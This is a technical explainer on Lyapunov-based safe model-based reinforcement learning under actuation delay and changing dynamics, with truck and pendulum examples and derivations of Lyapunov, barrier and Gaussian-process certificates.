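# Lyapunov-based safe model-based reinforcement learning under time delay and non-stationary dynamics

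## The control problem and its four ingredients

Lyapunov-based safe model-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for automatic control. A computer program learns a mathematical model of the system it controls, uses the model to plan actions, and accepts only plans for which a Lyapunov function proves the system stable. A Lyapunov function is, roughly, a measure of distance from the target that must decrease along every trajectory. These methods give engineers a proof of stability without requiring them to write the whole model by hand. However, the usual proof assumes that actions take effect immediately and that the system's equations do not change, and many real machines violate both assumptions. The control problem therefore has four ingredients: a learned model, a safety guarantee, a time delay, and changing dynamics.

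A heavy truck that follows another vehicle has all four. Molnar, Alan and colleagues (2022), in *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control*, studied such a truck and treated its slow response as a delay between command and effect. The equations of motion are short. *Safety Embedded Adaptive Control Using Barrier States* (2025) gives them for a car, with v for its speed, D for the gap to the vehicle ahead, v_L for that vehicle's speed, m for the mass and u for the force from engine or brakes:

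rate of change of v = (u − f₀ − f₁·v − f₂·v²) / m

rate of change of D = v_L − v

The three f's are unknown friction coefficients that the controller has to learn. In a truck, the mass m may also be unknown. *Optimizing the Driving Profile for Vehicle Mass Estimation* (2025) treats the mass as the only unknown and studies how to drive the vehicle to estimate it. The mass also changes with the load. *Theoretical Development and Numerical Validation of an Asymmetric Linear Bilateral Control Model* (2021) simulates trucks of 40,000 kg. If such a truck unloads half of that mass, it slows twice as hard under the same braking force, so a model that fits the loaded truck can be badly wrong after unloading.

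### States, actions, policies and rewards

The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For the truck, it is the speed and the gap, plus the speed of the vehicle ahead if that varies. The *action* is whatever the controller sets, here the force u. Time runs in steps, and the *transition dynamics* are the rule that turns the current state x(t) and action u(t) into the next state. Control engineers often write this rule as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t), where w(t) is random noise such as gusts and bumps.

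A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action based on the state. Each step yields a *reward*, a number that scores how well the step went. The truck, for example, might lose points for straying from the desired gap and for braking harshly. Reinforcement learning uses data, rather than known equations, to search for a policy that maximizes the expected total reward (the *return*). Many versions give later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ below 1 for every step that passes before it arrives.

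The name for this set-up is a Markov decision process, after the property on which it rests. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, write the Markov property as

p(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t), …, s(0)) = p(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)),

where s is the state and a the action. Given the present state and action, the rest of the past adds nothing to the forecast. Whether this holds depends on what the engineer puts into the state. The gap alone does not suffice, since a gap of 40 m now leads to different gaps a second later at different speeds. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, points out that most reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on the property and that delay violates it.

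### Learning a model and planning with it

A model-free method adjusts the policy directly from the rewards. A model-based method learns a model of the dynamics f and uses it to find a policy, which tends to take fewer trials on the real machine. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical loop. The controller runs its current policy for one *episode*, a run of T steps from some starting state, and records each state, action and next state. It adds them to a data buffer and refits the model to the buffer. It then plans by searching for the policy that would do best if the model were right, and uses that policy in the next episode.

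A bare prediction is of little use for a safety proof, because nobody knows how wrong it may be. Planning makes this worse: a planner seeks out whatever looks best in the model, and errors often look good. The model therefore has to supply an error bound with each prediction. Iten and colleagues build their theory on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns for every state–action pair z a best guess μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z), small near past data and large far from it. Suppose the true dynamics stay fixed and are regular enough in a precise sense. Then there is a number β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

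|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β·σ(z) for every z at once.

A model is *calibrated* if its stated bounds contain the truth with the stated probability. After a month on flat, dry motorways, the truck's model would have narrow bounds for gentle braking at cruising speed and wide bounds for an emergency stop on a wet hill.

A planner can use σ in two opposite ways. Iten and colleagues add a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted return, so that the policy visits situations where the model is poor and collects data there. A cautious planner avoids those situations, accepting an action only if it would be safe for every f inside the band. Safe learning requires some of both, although the two aims conflict. The computation a Gaussian process requires also grows with the cube of the number of data points, so for larger tasks Iten and colleagues switch to ensembles of neural networks, to which their proof of calibration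 does not apply.

### Delay in acting, in observing and in reward

Under an *actuation delay* (or action delay) of d steps, the command the system receives at time t is the one the controller issued at t − d. Under an *observation delay* of d steps, the controller sees at time t the state from t − d. Computing the action, or inference, also takes time. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) defines separate observation, inference and execution delays, then adds them up on the grounds that only the total matters for the decision.

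Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a controller with an observation delay and one with an equally long action delay have the same information when choosing the action for a given moment, provided that both start with the same information. The best achievable behaviour is therefore identical. In their experiments, however, the action-delay version was harder for standard algorithms to learn.

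At 24 m/s, the truck travels 12 m during the half second before its brakes begin to respond. Vehicle engineers distinguish this dead time from *lag*, in which the response begins at once but builds gradually. The 2021 truck-platoon model has one parameter for each. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, cites published examples of delays ranging from one step in simulated driving to 63 steps in the control of fluid flow.

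Commands and measurements sent over a wireless network arrive after a *random delay*, which varies from step to step, so several observations may arrive together or out of order. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) formally defines the observation delay so that it can grow by at most one step at a time, because if nothing new arrives, the latest measurement gets one step older. If messages carry no time stamps, the controller cannot tell which state it is looking at, and the dissertation found no reinforcement-learning work on this case.

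*Delayed reward* is a different problem from delayed action or observation. In chess, the only natural reward comes at the end of the game, and the difficulty is working out which moves earned it. In other tasks, every step has its own reward, but it arrives late. Neither kind of delay changes how the system responds to an action, such as how a truck responds to a brake command. Late rewards mostly slow learning, while late actions change how the system behaves under even a well-trained policy. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested two strong algorithms on four simulated tasks and found them less sensitive to late rewards than to late actions or observations. On most tasks, performance did not drop much until the reward delay reached about 100 steps, though it fell quickly on the hardest task, a walking humanoid. A stability certificate concerns the system's motion, so only delays in acting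 and observing threaten it.

### Drift, and how it differs from noise

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, calls a problem non-stationary when the distribution of at least one part of the decision process changes from one task to the next. *Drift* is such a change in the dynamics. It comes in several forms, and a method that handles one may fail on another.

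Iten and colleagues study drift *between episodes*. Episode n has its own dynamics f_n, which stay fixed during the episode, and the sum of all changes from one episode to the next stays under a budget. They produced this drift on a radio-controlled car by lowering the maximum throttle from run to run. The truck's dynamics drift in a similar way when a depot loads it differently each morning. Drift *within an episode* is harder for the controller to handle because a model refitted only at the end of a run comes too late, for example when brakes heat up and weaken on one long descent.

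In an *abrupt switch*, the dynamics jump, as when the driver uncouples a trailer. Tomashevskiy describes one family of models in which the system moves among a finite number of hidden modes, each with fixed dynamics, and another in which the dynamics can change only slowly. The distinction matters for proofs because a limit on total change allows either one large jump or many small steps of the same total size, whereas a limit on the rate of change rules out the jump.

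The *constraints* may also change. The truck needs a longer following distance in rain, even if the truck itself has not changed. Tomashevskiy notes that when engineers write the specification, they can often set constraints for only the first few episodes because they do not know the later ones.

Noise is different from drift. If the truck brakes many times from the same speed with the same command, noise alone scatters the stopping distances around a fixed average, and more data give a better estimate of that average. Under drift the average itself changes, so old records no longer describe the truck, and adding more of them can make the model worse. The two can look alike in a single short record. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that hidden wear in a motor or a sensor may show up as noise or as non-stationarity, depending on the circumstances. Whether a change counts as drift also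 depends partly on what the controller can measure. If the truck has a load sensor and its reading is included in the state, a change of load is just an observed change in the state.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Control engineers often call a system safe if it is *stable*, meaning that the state converges to a target and stays there, or stays near it under persistent noise. For example, the truck settles at the desired gap. Other researchers call a system safe if its state *never leaves a permitted set*. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this requirement as an inequality that every state must satisfy. Much of reinforcement learning uses a weaker definition, in which the *expected cumulative cost stays within a budget*. Each step incurs a cost c(t), for instance 1 whenever the gap is too short, and the policy must satisfy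 E[Σ γᵗ·c(t)] ≤ b for some budget b.

None of these implies the others. The car-following example in *Safety Embedded Adaptive Control Using Barrier States* has a desired speed of 24 m/s, a vehicle ahead at 14 m/s, and a permitted set D ≥ 1.8·v, where D is the gap in metres and v is the car's speed in metres per second. The two goals conflict because the gap shrinks by 10 m every second at 24 m/s, so the car eventually has to slow below its target speed to stay in the permitted set. Conversely, a controller can make a truck converge to its desired gap but hit the vehicle ahead if the truck overshoots first.

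The controller also cannot always keep the system within the permitted set, even if it starts there. At 24 m/s and a gap of 43.2 m, the car is exactly on the boundary of that set and has to brake at about 5.6 m/s² at once to stay inside. If its brakes respond half a second late, the gap shrinks by 5 m before the speed changes at all, and no command can prevent the violation. A *safe set* therefore contains only permitted states, and the controlled system never leaves it once inside.

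The budget version allows some violations by design. Without discounting, a budget of 0.1 per trip permits ten seconds of dangerous tailgating (at one step per second) on one trip in a hundred. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that its constraint does not guarantee safety on each trajectory. Its theorem holds with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, but it still concerns only average cost.

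Safety guarantees also differ in whether they cover training or only the final policy. Convergence is a property of a single fixed policy, so a proof of it normally covers only the final one, unless the method certifies every policy before running it. A requirement to stay within a permitted set can apply from the first step, as it must for a truck on a public road, but the controller then needs an initial policy already known to be safe, when its model is least accurate. A limit on expected cost can apply throughout training or only at the end. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the limit to every policy that runs during learning. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that other methods violate the constraints during training and satisfy them only at the end. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes a guarantee throughout training as typically out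 of reach for deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, and counts violations during training separately from those of the final policy.

Drift blurs this division because, if the truck keeps changing, the controller has to keep learning. Training never ends, so there is no later stage at which a weaker safety guarantee could become a stronger one. Tomashevskiy therefore calls for safety over the whole life of the system, including while it adjusts to each change.

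### The scalar example

A truck has too many parts for calculation by hand. A system whose state is a single number can still show delay, drift and a learned model at work:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t−d) + w(t), with a = 1.2 as the standard value.

Here x(t) is the deviation from the target, x = 0, at step t. Without control or noise, the deviation is multiplied by a at each step, so it grows by a fifth per step when a = 1.2. The controller issues the action u(t) at step t, and d is the actuation delay in whole steps, with d = 0 when there is no delay. Some theorems require a hard limit on the size of the noise w(t), while others require only that its spread be known.

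Learning a model of this system means estimating a from data, with a bound on the estimate's error. Under drift, a changes with time and becomes a(t). "Safe" may mean that x(t) tends to zero, that |x(t)| never exceeds some limit, or that the expected sum of some cost, say x(t)², stays below a set limit. With a delay, the system spends the first d steps executing actions from before step zero, so these must also be specified, and the simplest choice is to set them all to zero. In this example every action takes full effect and drift changes only a, whereas a heavier load on the truck weakens every braking command.

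## What a Lyapunov function proves

Under a fixed policy, the next state depends only on the present one, x(t+1) = f(x(t)), and control engineers call this system a closed loop. In the scalar example without delay or noise, the policy u(t) = −0.7·x(t) gives x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) − 0.7·x(t) = 0.5·x(t), so the deviation halves at every step. This formula shows convergence directly. Most nonlinear systems have no such formula, and a Lyapunov function proves convergence without one.

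### The conditions and why they suffice

Suppose that f(0) = 0, so that the system stays at the target once it is there. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (2018) defines two properties of such a target. It is *stable* if for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that a trajectory starting within δ of the target always stays within ε of it. It is *asymptotically stable* if, in addition, trajectories that start close enough converge to it. A continuous function V proves the second property if

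- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other state x,
- V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x other than 0.

If V never rises but doesn't always fall, the proof gives only the first property. In the scalar example, V(x) = x² works. Starting from x = 8, the state goes from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, and V falls from 64 to 16 to 4 to 1. With the policy u = −k·x, the loop multiplies the state by 1.2 − k at each step, so x² falls exactly when k is between 0.2 and 2.2.

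The argument for convergence has four steps.

1. The values V(x(0)), V(x(1)), … keep falling and cannot go below zero, so they approach some limit c ≥ 0.
2. Suppose c were positive. The state would then remain for ever in the region where V lies between c and V(x(0)), which does not contain the target. If that region is bounded and f is continuous, there is a fixed amount m > 0 by which V falls from every point in it, because a continuous positive function on a closed, bounded set has a positive minimum.
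3. After more than V(x(0))/m steps V would be negative, which is impossible. So c = 0.
4. V is zero only at the target, so the state converges to the target.

Step 2 fails if f jumps. For example, suppose x(t+1) = (x(t) + 1)/2 when x(t) is above 1 and x(t+1) = x(t)/2 otherwise. The function x² falls from every state except 0, but a state that starts at 3 moves to 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, always staying above 1. A controller that switches abruptly between two rules can create such a jump. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* rules out such jumps by requiring f to be locally Lipschitz, which means that near any state, a change in x changes f(x) by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

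### Level sets as safe sets

A level set of V contains all states with V(x) ≤ c for some number c. If the current state is in the set, V does not increase at the next step, so the next state is also in the set and, by induction, so is every later state. A level set inside the permitted region is therefore a safe set.

The shape of V limits which starting states this method can certify. If the scalar example has a wall at x = −5, so that the permitted states are those with x ≥ −5, the largest level set of x² that fits is the interval from −5 to 5. The starting state x = 8 lies outside that interval, although under u = −0.7·x the state would go from 8 to 4 to 2 and never come near the wall. A different V might certify that starting state.

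Level sets also show how far from the target the proof holds. Suppose the actuator's output is limited to ±2. At x = 10, the strongest correction gives 1.2·10 − 2 = 10, so the state stays at 10, and from x = 11 it grows to 11.2. Under the policy −0.7·x, cut off at ±2, x² falls for every deviation between 0 and 10. Every level set inside that range belongs to the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the controller is sure to reach the target. The engineer has to find a whole level set on which V falls. In a system with several state variables, a decrease within some box of states is not enough, because a trajectory can leave the box while V is falling, and V may rise outside it.

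### What bounded noise leaves of convergence

With noise, the third condition fails at the target itself. V(0) is zero, and any disturbance moves the state to a place where V is positive. Let the noise in the scalar example never exceed 1 in size, with u = −0.7·x as before:

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 1.

In the worst case, the noise pushes the state away from the target, and the next deviation has size 0.5·|x| + 1. This is smaller than |x| only if |x| > 2, so V must fall while the state is more than 2 from the target but may rise when it is closer. From any state with |x| ≤ 2, the next deviation is at most 0.5·2 + 1 = 2. The interval from −2 to 2 is therefore a safe set, and every trajectory either enters it or gets arbitrarily close to it. No smaller interval works, because a constant disturbance of 1 holds the state at 2.

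For noise of size at most W and a policy −k·x that stabilizes the loop, the same calculation gives a radius of W/(1 − |1.2 − k|). The radius is smallest at k = 1.2, where the policy cancels the deviation in one step and the radius is W. If the permitted region has a radius smaller than W, no policy can keep the state inside it under the worst noise. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a guarantee against it can only be probabilistic.

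### Barrier functions

Often the engineer only needs the state to stay out of some region, and where it settles matters less. A *barrier function* h is non-negative exactly on the set that the controller has to protect, and the controlled system satisfies

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − η)·h(x(t)), with η between 0 and 1.

Kushwaha and Biron (2025, revised 2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, state the condition with the opposite sign. If h starts at or above zero, then after t steps it is at least (1 − η)ᵗ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. η sets how fast the system may approach the boundary. For the car that has to keep a gap D of at least 1.8·v, h can be D − 1.8·v. With η = 0.1, a margin of 10 m may shrink to 9 m in one step and to 8.1 m in the next.

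Three policies for the scalar example show how the two kinds of certificate differ. Each runs without noise from x = 8. The wall is again at −5, so h(x) = x + 5.

| Policy | States | Converges to 0 | Stays at −5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.7·x | 8, 4, 2, 1, … | yes | yes |
| u = −1.9·x | 8, −5.6, 3.9, −2.7, … | yes | no |
| No action between −4 and 4; elsewhere, the action that makes the next state 1 | 8, 1, 1.2, 1.44, …, 4.3, 1, … | no | yes |

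The second policy overcorrects by multiplying the deviation by −0.7. x² roughly halves at each step, so the Lyapunov proof is valid, but the first step lands beyond the wall. The third policy works like a thermostat. From any permitted state, the next state is at least −4.8, so h stays positive and satisfies the barrier condition with η = 1. But the target is unstable, because any small nonzero deviation grows by a fifth per step until it passes 4.

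Every Lyapunov function V supplies a family of barrier functions c − V, one for each level c, because c − V never falls if V never rises (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*). The converse does not hold, as the thermostat shows. When an engineer wants both properties, the two conditions can conflict. Kushwaha and Biron give the example of a cart that balances a pole on a short track. Near the end of the track, the controller may have to let the Lyapunov function rise for a while to keep the cart on the rails. Dawson and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to choose the smallest action that satisfies the barrier condition strictly and the Lyapunov condition up to some slack, with a penalty on the slack. The system can then get stuck if no safe direction leads closer to the target.

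### Letting a learner choose only among descending actions

These proofs apply to a fixed policy, but a learner keeps changing its policy and tries random actions. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by restricting the actions. The designer first finds a Lyapunov function by hand, then gives the learner only actions that reduce it. The same proof therefore holds whether the learner is well trained, badly trained or choosing at random.

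Their first theorem uses a fixed minimum decrease in L instead of the continuity argument. Let L be positive outside a goal set, and suppose every available action either takes the system into the goal set or lowers L by at least Δ. Then, from any state s, the system reaches the goal set within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. Until then, it stays in the set of states where L is at most L(s).

A second theorem covers random dynamics, where descent often can't be guaranteed at every step. It assumes that L has an upper bound U outside the goal set. At each step, regardless of what happened before, the learner must pick a suitable action with probability at least q, and such an action must lower L by Δ, or reach the goal, with probability at least p. Then n = ⌈U/Δ⌉ successes in a row are enough to reach the goal, and such a run has probability at least (pq)ⁿ. The chance that m successive blocks of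 n steps all fail is at most (1 − (pq)ⁿ)ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as m grows. The system therefore eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, though not necessarily within any fixed time. This guarantee can mean very little. Perkins and Barto observe that in a noisy pendulum task, every controller, even one that applies no torque, eventually brings the pendulum near upright with probability 1, because the noise alone is enough to move it there.

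Perkins and Barto's main test was a simulated, noise-free pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly, so it had to swing back and forth to gain energy. If θ is the angle from upright and θ̇ is its rate of change, the energy in suitable units is 1 + cos θ + θ̇²/2, which equals 2 when the pendulum stands still and upright. They defined L as 2 minus the energy. Since the energy changes at the rate θ̇·u, a torque u in the direction of motion lowers L. They built two controllers on this rule, one with full torque and one with half, and modified both so that they could not stall where the torque balances gravity. The learner chose between them every second. When the energy reached 2, the motor switched off and the pendulum coasted upright. They also tested learners with fewer restrictions. They trained each version in 25 independent runs of 20,000 trials and tested it after every trial.

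| Actions available to the learner | First 10 tests that reached the goal | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two energy-raising controllers | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| These two, plus constant torque either way | 96.0% | 19.8 s | over 900 s |
| Constant torque only | 82.4% | 19.5 s | over 900 s |
| Constant torque and a standard balancing controller, without the coasting phase | 50.4% | 18.7 s | over 900 s |

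The fully restricted learner was the only one that reached the goal in every trial, but it ended up the slowest. When the pendulum reverses direction its speed is near zero, so it gains little energy whatever the motor does. Braking the pendulum to turn it round sooner is faster, but this briefly reduces its energy, which the descent rule forbids. The learner was still faster than the simple rule of always raising energy at full torque, which took 24.83 s.

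The guarantee holds even if the learner makes mistakes, but it can fail if the designer's model of the system is wrong. Perkins and Barto derived the Lyapunov function's decrease from known equations for the pendulum, and they note that such a solution is valid only if the real system behaves enough like the equations. A learned model can replace these equations only if it comes with error bounds.

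### The same name for a bound on expected cost

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticize such methods because the designer has to craft the Lyapunov function without principled guidance. Their own method computes one, but the function has a different meaning. They use the budget definition of safety, with a constraint cost c(x) for each state x and a budget b for the expected total over a trial, and call this set-up a *constrained Markov decision process*. Their Lyapunov function L is an upper bound on the constraint cost still to come. It is zero once the trial has ended and non-negative before that, and it satisfies

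c(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x) for every state x before the end, and L(x₀) ≤ b,

where x′ is the next state under the policy and x₀ is the starting state. In words, L must fall on average by at least the cost that the system has just incurred.

Applying the inequality repeatedly shows why this keeps the policy within its budget. L(x₀) is at least c(x₀) plus the expected value of L one step later, which is at least the expected cost of the second step plus the expected value of L after it, and so on until the trial ends. The expected total cost is therefore at most L(x₀), which is at most b. This replaces a limit on the whole trial with a separate condition at each state, which is linear in the action probabilities and easy for an optimizer to handle. The inequality does not require the state to approach any target, and L may stay constant forever while the cost is zero. Chow and colleagues separately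 assume that every trial ends within a fixed time.

Chow and colleagues construct L from a baseline policy that already meets the budget. They spread the unused budget over the trial as an extra cost ε per step, and let L be the baseline's expected total of the budgeted cost and this extra cost. Suppose the budget is 5, the baseline's expected cost is 2 and a trial lasts 60 steps on average. Then ε = (5 − 2)/60 = 0.05, and at every state an improved policy may choose actions that make the expected value of L at the next state up to 0.05 higher than under the baseline. The improved policy becomes the next baseline. Chow and colleagues prove that if the first policy meets the budget, all later ones do, and that the ordinary task cost never increases from one policy to the next. They also prove that the allowed policies include the best one if the baseline is already close enough to it, but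 this condition is hard to check.

The guarantee limits expected cost, so individual trips can still far exceed the budget. Suppose a robot takes a shortcut that is clear 95% of the time and otherwise leads across a patch with constraint cost 10, and the budget b is 0.5. Set L = 10 on the patch, L = 0 at the destination and L = 0.5 at the start. The Lyapunov condition holds on the patch, where 10 + 0 ≤ 10, and at the start, where 0 + 0.05·10 ≤ 0.5. The policy therefore counts as safe, although one trip in twenty incurs twenty times the budget. If each violation has a cost of at least 1, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of any violation during a trip by b. This bound is useful only when b is small, and it is uninformative once b reaches 1.

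Chow and colleagues used budgets of 1 and 5 in experiments where a robot crossed a 25-by-25 grid. The robot incurred a constraint cost of 1 each time it was on an obstacle, and 5% of the time it made a random move. With known transition probabilities, their policy-iteration method performed well and stayed within the budget at every obstacle density. The usual alternative, which adds a penalty for violations to the objective and tunes its weight, began to exceed the budget as obstacles became denser. In versions with neural networks and unknown probabilities, once the algorithm found a policy within the budget, later policies also stayed within it. However, the proof doesn't cover these versions exactly, because the networks only approximate L. These methods were also awkward to use with continuous actions, such as a braking force. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*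 (2019) aimed to solve this problem.

### How the family has grown

Kushwaha and Biron name Perkins and Barto's method as the earliest use of Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning. In the work they reviewed, the field has shifted from model-based to model-free methods since 2017, and its most active branch since 2022 has combined Lyapunov and barrier functions. They find that most model-based methods give strict guarantees, while model-free methods tend to give weaker, probabilistic bounds.

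Some methods still use the function as a certificate, but others use it as a constraint on each policy update, and a third group uses it only as a training signal, for example by adding a reward bonus for every step that lowers V. A policy that forgoes the bonus can still have a higher total reward, so this training signal proves nothing about the final policy. Kushwaha and Biron report violation rates of 1–10% for such reward shaping, compared with zero or nearly zero for methods that correct each unsafe action before the system executes it. They caution that the tasks and measures in these studies usually differ too much for a direct comparison.

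### Where the function comes from

All of these proofs require someone to find a Lyapunov function. Perkins and Barto concede that this may not be easy, and Dawson and colleagues write that designing one by hand takes intuition and luck. The search itself needs no guarantee, because the proof holds for any candidate that satisfies the inequalities, however it was found. Testing a candidate that fails wastes only the engineer's time. Researchers can therefore use the candidates that reinforcement learning produces as a by-product.

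The most natural candidate for a Lyapunov function is the *value function* J(x), the total future cost of following a policy from state x. Suppose each step's cost q(x) is positive everywhere except at the target. Without noise or discounting, J(x) = q(x) + J(x′), so J falls by q(x) at each step. In the scalar example with u = −0.7·x and q(x) = x², J(x) = x²·(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = (4/3)·x², a valid Lyapunov function computed from the cost and policy rather than guessed.

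This does not always hold when future costs are discounted. With a discount factor γ, the equation becomes J(x) = q(x) + γ·J(x′), and J decreases only where (1 − γ)·J(x) < q(x). For example, the weak policy u = −0.1·x multiplies the deviation by 1.1 at every step, so the system diverges. With γ = 0.8, however, later costs count so little that J is finite, at 31.25·x², even though it rises by 21% per step. A low discounted cost therefore does not prove stability, and the decrease in J must be checked separately.

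*A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) therefore uses the discounted cost as its candidate Lyapunov function V and adds the decrease in V as a separate constraint during training. Because a model-free learner cannot test every state, the constraint applies only to an average over the states that the policy visits, and the theorem guarantees only that the expected cost tends to zero. The method achieved the lowest average cost on seven of ten simulated robot tasks. This is good evidence of performance, but V can still rise from individual states when it decreases on average.

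Using a value function as the candidate also ties it to one cost function. A neural network can represent a wider range of shapes. Sum-of-squares programming, the main older technique for finding Lyapunov functions automatically, requires polynomial dynamics and, according to Dawson and colleagues, scales poorly with the number of state variables. To train a network as a Lyapunov function, the program samples states and penalizes the network if V is negative, if V rises from one step to the next, or if V(0) is not zero. The penalty can reach zero on all samples even if V still rises somewhere between them.

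*On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems* (2024) closes part of this gap when recorded transitions are available but a model is not. For each recorded state, its test requires the highest V among all next states the data allow to be lower than the current V. Extending such a test to all the states between the recorded ones takes further assumptions and a lot of computation.

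## Learning a model and a certified policy together

To certify states between the recorded ones, an engineer needs a model with known error bounds and a limit on how quickly the dynamics change from one state to the next. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses both to learn a model and a policy together, and certifies each policy before running it. The method starts with a policy that works only near the target. It collects data inside the region where it can prove that this policy works, refits the model, and then looks for a policy it can certify on a larger region. "Safe" here means the system never leaves the region of attraction, so it can always return to the target.

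### Why better data enlarge the certified region

In the scalar example, the controller could not recover from deviations of 10 or more when its actions were limited to ±2. If its actions are limited to ±1 instead, again without delay or noise, the strongest correction reduces a deviation x > 0 only if 1.2·x − 1 < x, so the controller can recover from every state with |x| < 5. For any other a above 1, the limit on |x| is 1/(a − 1).

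In this case, however, a is unknown. Suppose the data show only that it lies between 1.1 and 1.3. A certificate must hold for every value in this range, and the worst is 1.3, for which the limit is 1/0.3, or about 3.33. The policy u = −1.2·x, cut off at ±1, brings the state to zero from anywhere within that distance for every a in the range. A start at x = 4 would also succeed if a is 1.2, but it cannot be certified yet, because with a = 1.3 the state would go from 4 to 4.2 and keep growing.

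| Largest value of a that the data allow | Certified distance from the target |
|---|---|
| 1.30 | 3.33 |
| 1.25 | 4.00 |
| 1.21 | 4.76 |
| 1.20 (the true value) | 5.00 |

Measurements are most useful far from the target. If the controller can measure the next state to within 0.1, a measurement at x determines a to within 0.1/|x|. At x = 3.3, a reading that happens to be exact would prove that a is at most 1.230, which would extend the limit to 4.34. Another such reading at x = 4.3 would lower the bound to 1.223 and extend the limit to 4.48. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes in general terms how the safe region limits the data that a learner can collect and how the model, in turn, limits the region that the learner can call safe.

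### Error bounds from a Gaussian process

In most systems the unknown is a whole function and not a single number. Berkenkamp and colleagues split the dynamics into two parts, f = h + g. The engineer derives h from physics, for instance from a truck's nominal mass, and the controller learns the remaining error g with a Gaussian process. Suppose it has visited n state–action pairs and recorded in a list y how far each measured next state differed from the prediction of h. For a system with one state variable, the model's best guess μ and standard deviation σ at a new pair z are

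μ(z) = h(z) + κ(z)ᵀ·(K + s²·I)⁻¹·y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − κ(z)ᵀ·(K + s²·I)⁻¹·κ(z).

The *kernel* k(z, z′) expresses how closely the engineer expects the error g at z to resemble the error at z′. The vector κ(z) contains the kernel values between z and each data point, and the matrix K contains those for each pair of data points. I is the identity matrix, and s² is the variance of the measurement noise.

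For example, suppose the model has a single data point, with k(z, z) = 1 and s² = 0.01, and the measured next state differs from h's prediction by 0.5. At a nearby pair, where the kernel value is 0.9, the model corrects h by 0.9·0.5/1.01 ≈ 0.45, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.45. At a distant pair, where the kernel value is 0.1, the correction is only about 0.05, and the standard deviation falls only to 0.995.

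The safety proof needs a multiple β of σ that is large enough to contain the truth everywhere. Berkenkamp and colleagues take it from earlier results on Gaussian processes:

β = B + 4·s·√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

B is an upper bound on the norm of g. The kernel defines this norm, which is large for functions that vary sharply. The *information capacity* γ (not a discount factor here) is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about g. For common kernels, γ grows more slowly than the number of measurements. With this β, the model stays calibrated after every update with probability at least 1 − δ. The noise need not be Gaussian, as long as large errors are rare enough.

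With B = 1, s = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, β is about 2.6. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises β only to 2.8, so higher confidence requires only a slightly larger β. An error in B is more serious. The engineer has to supply B, and no finite set of measurements can confirm it, because g may vary sharply between the data points.

### Checking the decrease on a grid

For the theory, the engineer also supplies a Lyapunov function V. Let L_V be its *Lipschitz constant*, the most that V can change per unit of distance. An error of β·σ in the predicted state then changes V by at most L_V·β·σ, so the highest plausible value of V after taking action u in state x is

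U(x, u) = V(μ(x, u)) + L_V·β·σ(x, u).

If U(x, π(x)) < V(x) under the policy π, V decreases at x with high probability. A computer can't test infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues lay a grid over them such that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. At the grid points they require a larger decrease:

U(x, π(x)) < V(x) − L·τ, with L = L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_V,

where L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. The margin L·τ covers everything that can change between a grid point and a state at distance τ:

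- The current value V(x) changes by at most L_V·τ.
- The policy's action changes by at most L_π·τ, so the state and action together change by at most (L_π + 1)·τ.
- The next state therefore changes by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ, and its V-value by at most L_V times that.

A grid point that passes therefore certifies all the states around it. If every grid point in a level set of V passes, the level set lies inside the true region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ.

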